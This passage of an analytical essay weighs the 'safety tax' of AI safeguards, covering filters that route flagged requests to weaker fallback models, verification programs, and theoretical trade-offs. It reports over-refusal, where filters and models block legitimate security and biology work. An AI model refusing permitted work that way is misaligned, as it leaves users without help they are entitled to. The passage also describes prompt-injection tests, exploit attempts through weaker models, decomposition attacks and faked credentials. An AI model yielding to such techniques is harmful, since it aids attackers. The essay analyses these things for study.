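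Vals AI's overall index barely changed, because most of its tests have little to do with biology, chemistry or security. A law firm can ignore the filters, but a chemist who uses the API without a fallback would find more than a third of such questions blocked. With a fallback, the chemist would hardly notice the filters on this test, because a weaker model can answer most of the questions. The difference between the two models would be clearer in a long research project.

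Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, compares Fable with other models that customers can buy, not with Mythos. On its test of professional work from 44 occupations, Fable 5.1 had an Elo rating of 1853 and Opus 5 had 1824, so Fable would be expected to win about 54% of comparisons between them. In a later test of long office projects, Fable 5.2 met more of the grading criteria than Opus 5.5 (66.1% against 61.2%) but had a slightly lower Elo rating (1785 against 1800). These results don't measure the safety tax, because Fable and Opus have different weights.

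### A weaker model gets the riskiest requests

Fallback lets users keep working, but it can also reduce safety. The filters send the requests that look most dangerous to an older model, which may be easier to manipulate.

Anthropic had this problem when it tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection with its filters on. paddo reports that in one coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable, and no attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable answered itself. Against a stronger attacker, the filters diverted 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through a fallback model's reply rather than any of the 2,826 that Fable wrote.

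These figures don't prove that Fable would have withstood the diverted attacks, because the filters may have left it with the easier ones. In a more informative comparison, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with fallback behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. On those requests, the filter makes the product less capable and less safe. Blocking flagged requests outright would avoid the loss of safety, but users whose requests were wrongly flagged would get no answer.

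### The argument over blocked work

Security workers have complained that the filters block legitimate defensive work. Paddo cites a Hacker News commenter who had joined Anthropic's verification program and still found Fable unusable for detection engineering (writing rules that spot attacks). This is one person's experience, but it fits Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5.

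The August update helped biologists more, though not in every field. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that dual-use work in virology and toxicology remained blocked. The 85% reduction in fallbacks is therefore a poor measure of a virologist's experience, because most of a virologist's questions may fall in the remaining 15%.

Anthropic defends strict thresholds by citing the unfiltered model's abilities. It says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that the filters keep Fable from giving attackers that advantage. In biology, the company judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new weapon. It chose a wider margin of safety for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor, and accepted that this would block some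 harmless work.

Some evidence suggests that the strictness works. According to paddo, the testing company Trajectory Labs sent 6,500 requests over 74 hours and never obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The four exploits it obtained all involved a second, weaker model. This shows that a strict filter is hard to beat, but not that a more precise one would be easier to beat.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the range of biology questions that went to Opus 4.8 comically broad, but replied to critics that the real alternative to a filtered Fable was Opus, not an unfiltered Fable. On this view, a biologist whose question goes to Opus is no worse off than before the launch, and everyone else has a better model.

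The reply is strong if Anthropic would otherwise have held the model back, and the company's account of the launch supports that. Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to release Fable sooner. In Leike's terms, it accepted a larger performance tax to reduce the time-to-deployment tax. The less sensitive biology filter arrived two months later. If Anthropic had waited for it, biologists would still have used Opus during those months, and all other users would have had to use it too.

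But the argument depends on the fallback working. It doesn't cover a developer whose agent stops at a blocked API request, or one whose task suffers when the model changes halfway through. It also doesn't cover July's stricter security filter, which took away help that programmers had received from Fable in June. And Opus is the alternative only for customers who stay with Anthropic. If a competitor's model of similar ability answers the question, the false alarm leaves the user, and perhaps Anthropic, worse off.

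### Access for verified users

Even an accurate filter cannot identify who is making a request. A hospital's security team and a criminal group may need the same analysis of the same program, so Anthropic vets applicants and relaxes the filters for those it approves.

At first, Mythos 5 was available only to partners that defend critical software, through Project Glasswing. By September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the users of Mythos 5.1 as vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. The Life Sciences Verification Program had just enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, and accepted only US organizations. The Cyber Verification Program didn't yet include Mythos, so Anthropic referred security teams to Opus 5 for work that Fable would not do.

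Both programs have since grown. Organizations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Security teams can also apply for fewer restrictions on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. With version 5.1, each program relaxed the filters only in its own field, so approval for biology did not automatically relax the security filters.

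Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's enterprise customers, offers more limited access to Mythos 5.1. It uses the model to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. Customers see the model's findings but can't give it arbitrary instructions. This restores part of the lost ability for one common defensive task and avoids most of the risk of handing over the model itself.

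Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 cost the same, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The main burden on an applicant is therefore the time spent applying and waiting, which is harder on a small laboratory than on a large company. Independent researchers and students may have no organization to apply through. Institutions outside the United States could not join the life sciences program when it began.

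OpenAI introduced a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals who verify their identity face fewer restrictions on defensive security work, and companies can request the same access for whole teams. OpenAI now also has a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic lists that model at 61% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3%, but the two companies used different tasks, so the scores don't show which model would be more useful to a verified defender.

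## Whether some loss is unavoidable

Developers have already reduced many of the losses described so far, for example by training on fewer unfamiliar examples or loosening an overcautious filter. A perfect method might eliminate the safety tax, or some conflict between safety and usefulness might remain. Which is true depends on the trade-off frontier, where neither safety nor capability can improve without reducing the other.

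### A model inside the frontier and a model on it

Suppose that developers could build only four models, with these invented scores.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% |
| B | 90% | 86% |
| C | 98% | 75% |
| D | 80% | 80% |

Model D is inside the frontier. If its developer used B's training method, it would refuse 10 points more of the harmful requests and complete 6 points more of the ordinary tasks. Model B is on the frontier. Moving from B to C gains 8 points of safety but loses 11 points on ordinary tasks, while moving to A gains 4 points on ordinary tasks but loses 30 points of safety.

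Real models can be far from the best possible trade-off between avoiding over-refusal and avoiding harmful replies. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, for instance, Airavata did worse than Qwen2.5-7B on both.

Suppose a new method produces model E, which refuses 95% of harmful requests and completes 88% of ordinary tasks. Model B is then inside the frontier too, and the loss that seemed necessary was due only to the limits of the older methods. Comparing existing models can therefore show that a loss is avoidable, but showing that it is unavoidable requires an argument about every possible model.

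### Requests that look the same

Dual-use requests provide an argument that some loss is unavoidable. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine designer needs to know this, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system.

Suppose 100 people ask a model the same question in the same words, and 2 of them intend harm. A model that sees only the text can't distinguish them from the others. If it always answers, it helps 98 legitimate users and 2 attackers. If it always refuses, it helps nobody. If it answers half the time at random, it helps 49 legitimate users and 1 attacker on average. For each attacker it refuses, it also refuses 49 legitimate users on average, and further training can't improve that ratio because the text doesn't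 show who intends harm.

Refusing is the better policy if one harmful answer does more than 49 times as much damage as one legitimate answer does good. That may be true of a question about a pandemic virus but not of one about picking locks. Both refusing and answering give worse results than a system could achieve if it knew who was asking.

Attackers can also increase the overlap. In a decomposition attack, they split an obviously harmful request into several questions that each look like ordinary research. Refusing the original request then offers little protection, so the developer has to either have the model refuse some of the ordinary-looking questions or accept the risk.

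### The conflict between robustness and accuracy

A second argument comes from research on classifiers. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that making a classifier resist small, deliberate changes to its input can force it to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

In their artificial task, the classifier must predict a label, *y*, that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. It receives one strong clue, which equals *y* 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each a random number with an average of *ηy* and a variance of 1. If there are 10,000 weak clues and *η* is 0.03, each one predicts *y* barely better than chance. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

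An attacker may then shift every clue by 0.06. This moves the average of the weak clues from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, so that average nearly always points to the wrong label. The strong clue hardly changes, because its value is +1 or −1.

The classifier has to decide what to do when the strong clue and the weak clues disagree. Without an attack, they disagree about 5% of the time, and the weak clues are nearly always right. Under attack, they disagree about 95% of the time, and the strong clue is right. A classifier that follows the strong clue in a fifth of disagreements gives up 1 point of ordinary accuracy and gains 19 points under attack. In general, if the strong clue is right with probability *p* and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most *δ*,

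$$\text{accuracy under attack}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* at 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

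The same reasoning applies to language models when an attacker can fake a useful clue. Most people who say they are nurses may well be nurses, so the claim helps a model decide whether to discuss lethal doses of a drug. But an attacker can easily fool a model that trusts the claim by typing the same words. Ignoring the claim prevents this but makes the model refuse some nurses.

The proof covers one constructed task and does not address tasks where the reliable clue is always right, so it does not show that safety training must make a model worse at algebra. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the safety tax to this kind of robustness training and defines it as a loss that "inevitably" follows safety fine-tuning. That goes well beyond the theorem. The conflict can also be small in practice. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling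 Laws*, reanalyzed public data on small language models that researchers had trained to detect spam despite attacks. In all 16 training runs, the attack success rate fell to 10% or less, while ordinary accuracy stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

### Safety lost through capability training

The conflict also runs in the other direction, because training a safe model in a new skill can make it less safe. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyzed a company that fine-tunes a model on its own task and adds some safety examples to preserve the model's good behavior. The training minimizes

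$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\times\text{safety loss}$$

where *λ* is the weight on the safety examples. The analysis assumes that log-probabilities stay within a fixed limit and that the model can represent the ideal answers to both sets of prompts. Under these assumptions, the capability that the company gives up by including the safety examples has an upper limit:

$$\text{capability loss}\le\lambda\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both sets}}\hat D(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

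The sum covers only prompts that occur in both sets. *D̂*(*x*) is prompt *x*'s share of the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how much the ideal safe answer, *μ̂*, differs from the ideal task answer, *μ<sub>f</sub>*. For example, the limit is 0.05 if *λ* is 1, a tenth of the safety data overlaps with the task, and the average divergence on those prompts is 0.5. If no prompt occurs in both sets, the limit is zero.

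A second bound covers the safety lost during the same training. Part of this bound shrinks as *λ* grows. The rest depends on how closely the company's safety examples match the ones that originally made the model safe, which its developer may never have published.

Both results limit how large a loss can be, but neither shows that there must be one, despite the word "fundamental" in the title. The assumptions are also optimistic. The proof of the capability bound relies on a model that gives ideal task answers to task prompts and ideal safe answers to all others, and real training may never find such a model. Training on refusal examples made s1.1-32B much worse at mathematics even though the examples contained no mathematics problems, so at least some real losses must come from something other than overlap between safety prompts and task prompts.

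The experiments with Llama-2-7B fit the theory but provide little evidence about refusals, because Chen and colleagues used Orca, a collection of general instructions, as their safety data. Fine-tuning on code, which overlaps least with Orca, gave the smallest capability loss.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tested the effect on actual harmful requests. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 assistants on 10,000 harmless worked examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. Afterwards, the 3B model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations could still separate harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy. The models could apparently still distinguish harmful requests but had become less likely to refuse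 them.

The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty on changes along the internal direction that separates refusing from complying. The harmful share fell to 10.0% and 11.3%. GPQA scores were 2.7 and 4.4 points lower than after training without the penalty, though differences of that size could be due to chance. The original problem, lower safety with intact reasoning, did not appear in a 14B Qwen model, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B.

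### Two theories of how safety erodes

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this erosion is built into fine-tuning. They assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions among the model's weights, that the first updates for an unrelated task avoid those directions, and that the curvature of the task's loss bends later updates towards them. The distance moved along the sensitive directions then grows at least with the square of training time, *t*, and the damage grows with the square of that distance:

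$$\text{safety loss}\ \gtrsim\ c\,t^4$$

Here *c* is a constant that depends on the task and the model. Doubling the training time multiplies this minimum loss by 16. Projecting updates away from the sensitive directions at the start would not be enough, because the danger develops later. But the result applies only early in training and where all the assumptions hold, so it doesn't establish that every new skill reduces safety. A method that tracked the curvature might also avoid the loss.

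In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They prove that training leaves the rate of safe replies unchanged if a reply's correctness is independent of its safety. Suppose half of a model's replies are correct, and 10% of replies are unsafe whether or not they are correct. Training that raises the correct share to 90% leaves 10% of replies unsafe. If instead 15% of correct replies and 5% of incorrect ones are unsafe, the same training raises the overall unsafe share from 10% to 14%.

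In their experiments, this kind of reinforcement learning lowered the average rate of harmful replies by 3.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by about 25 points. Some results still got worse with reinforcement learning. For example, the 32B model's rate of harmful replies on the largest test rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. Some of the biggest improvements came from a mathematics model that was very unsafe to begin with, and the two training methods used different data. The results are good evidence against a large, universal loss, but they don't show that safety never declines.

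### Requests that a constraint does not cover

On recognizably harmless requests, the only unavoidable loss is the computation needed to run a safety filter. A perfect filter added to an unrestricted model would block every harmful request and leave everything else alone, so someone who asked for a French translation would get the same answer as without the filter. Any other loss on such requests comes from an imperfect filter or from training that affected more than it needed to.

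Many refusals also fall outside the area where dangerous and legitimate uses overlap. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines requests for help in getting around rules, including rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In cases that required no dangerous knowledge, models helped more often when the rule had such a flaw, but still only 40.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% when it did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped in 64.3% of the flawed-rule cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42.9%, so at least part of this over-refusal is avoidable.

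### More information and partial answers

Where requests overlap, a developer can still get a better result by using information beyond the text or by giving a partial answer. In the example of the 100 identical questions, suppose that 70 of the 98 legitimate users can prove they work in a certified laboratory, and that a partial answer gives a legitimate user 60% of the value of a full one and an attacker 10% of the help. The table shows both value and help in units of one full answer.

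| Policy | Value to legitimate users | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 98 | 2 |
| Answer half at random | 49 | 1 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only verified users, if no attacker is certified | 70 | 0 |
| Answer only verified users, if one attacker is certified | 70 | 1 |
| Give everyone a partial answer | 58.8 | 0.2 |

Verification beats random answering even if one attacker has a certificate. Partial answers also do well under these assumptions, but they require separating the useful part from the dangerous part. For the question about viral proteins, a vaccine designer and an attacker may need the same detail.

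Wybitul points out that if a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can only benefit. Extending verification to questions that the model now answers would also stop some decomposition attacks but would inconvenience legitimate users. By an estimate from Anthropic's usage data, even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Those queries would come disproportionately from biologists, some of whom live in countries without a suitable certificate. Verification also links people's identities to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance.

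### Whether larger models lose less

A more capable model should be better at spotting clues in the text, such as the difference between killing a computer process and killing a person. It could therefore tell apart some requests that look identical to a weaker model, though not requests that are actually identical. This helps users only if the more capable model decides whether to answer, but external classifiers caused most of Claude Opus 5's missing answers when Jordan tested it on OR-Bench's hard subset.

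Giving a model more time to reason doesn't always improve its judgment either. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen3 models on harmful requests with thinking mode off and on.

| Model size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
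| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Thinking made the answers less safe at every model size, although the difference at 8 billion parameters was small enough to be chance. Safety improved with size up to 4 billion parameters and then stopped improving. *aiXamine* (2026) reports a similar plateau at about 4 billion in several model families and finds that the developer's choice of safety training matters more than size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), however, reports that in most open-source families, larger models are more vulnerable to attacks.

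These comparisons across model sizes measure how safe each model is, but not how much capability it lost to safety training. The gains that Bai and colleagues reported for large models in 2022 don't measure this either, because they include the benefits of assistant training.

Canale measured something closer to Leike's development tax, the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target. The formula is

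$$B(N)=a\,N^{\alpha}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *B* is the training computation needed, and *a* is a constant. If *α* is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. For the spam classifiers, *α* was 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times the computation. As a share of pretraining computation, the effort fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

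Canale then trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct several faults, requiring their MMLU scores to stay within 2 points of the starting value. The exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for stated preferences, such as a desire for power. It was 0.89 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but that estimate was too uncertain to show whether effort grows more slowly than model size. For false answers and stated preferences, the exponent also rose towards 1 among the larger models, so the advantage of size may not continue. These results suggest that some corrections get relatively easier with scale, but they don't cover refusals of dangerous requests.

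### Side effects and the purpose of the constraint

A single figure for the safety tax can combine losses that nobody wants with losses that the developer intended. Suppose an unrestricted model completes 900 of 1,000 requests and its safe counterpart completes 840, a tax of 6 points. The 60 lost requests might break down as follows:

| Lost requests | Number | What could recover them |
|---|---|---|
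| Mathematics problems the safe model gets wrong | 25 | Better training |
| Doctors' questions that look identical to a poisoner's | 15 | Information about the user, or in part a partial answer |
| Requests for working instructions for an attack | 20 | Only removing the constraint |

The mathematics errors are a side effect. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results with LoRA suggest that the model could refuse to plan an attack and still solve those problems. Correcting all 25 errors would reduce the performance loss to 3.5 points without making the model less safe.

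The constraint is meant to withhold the attack instructions, so a safe model that matched the unrestricted one on those 20 requests would have failed. The developer doesn't want to refuse the doctors' questions, but while the model receives only the text, it has too little information, and no change to its training can recover those answers.

These losses can also move in opposite directions as models improve. Better methods may remove the mathematics errors, but as models gain expertise, the answers they withhold become more dangerous to release and more valuable to the professionals who can't get them. Safety training could therefore lower scores on hacking or virology tests by a larger amount, even as it does less damage to everything else.
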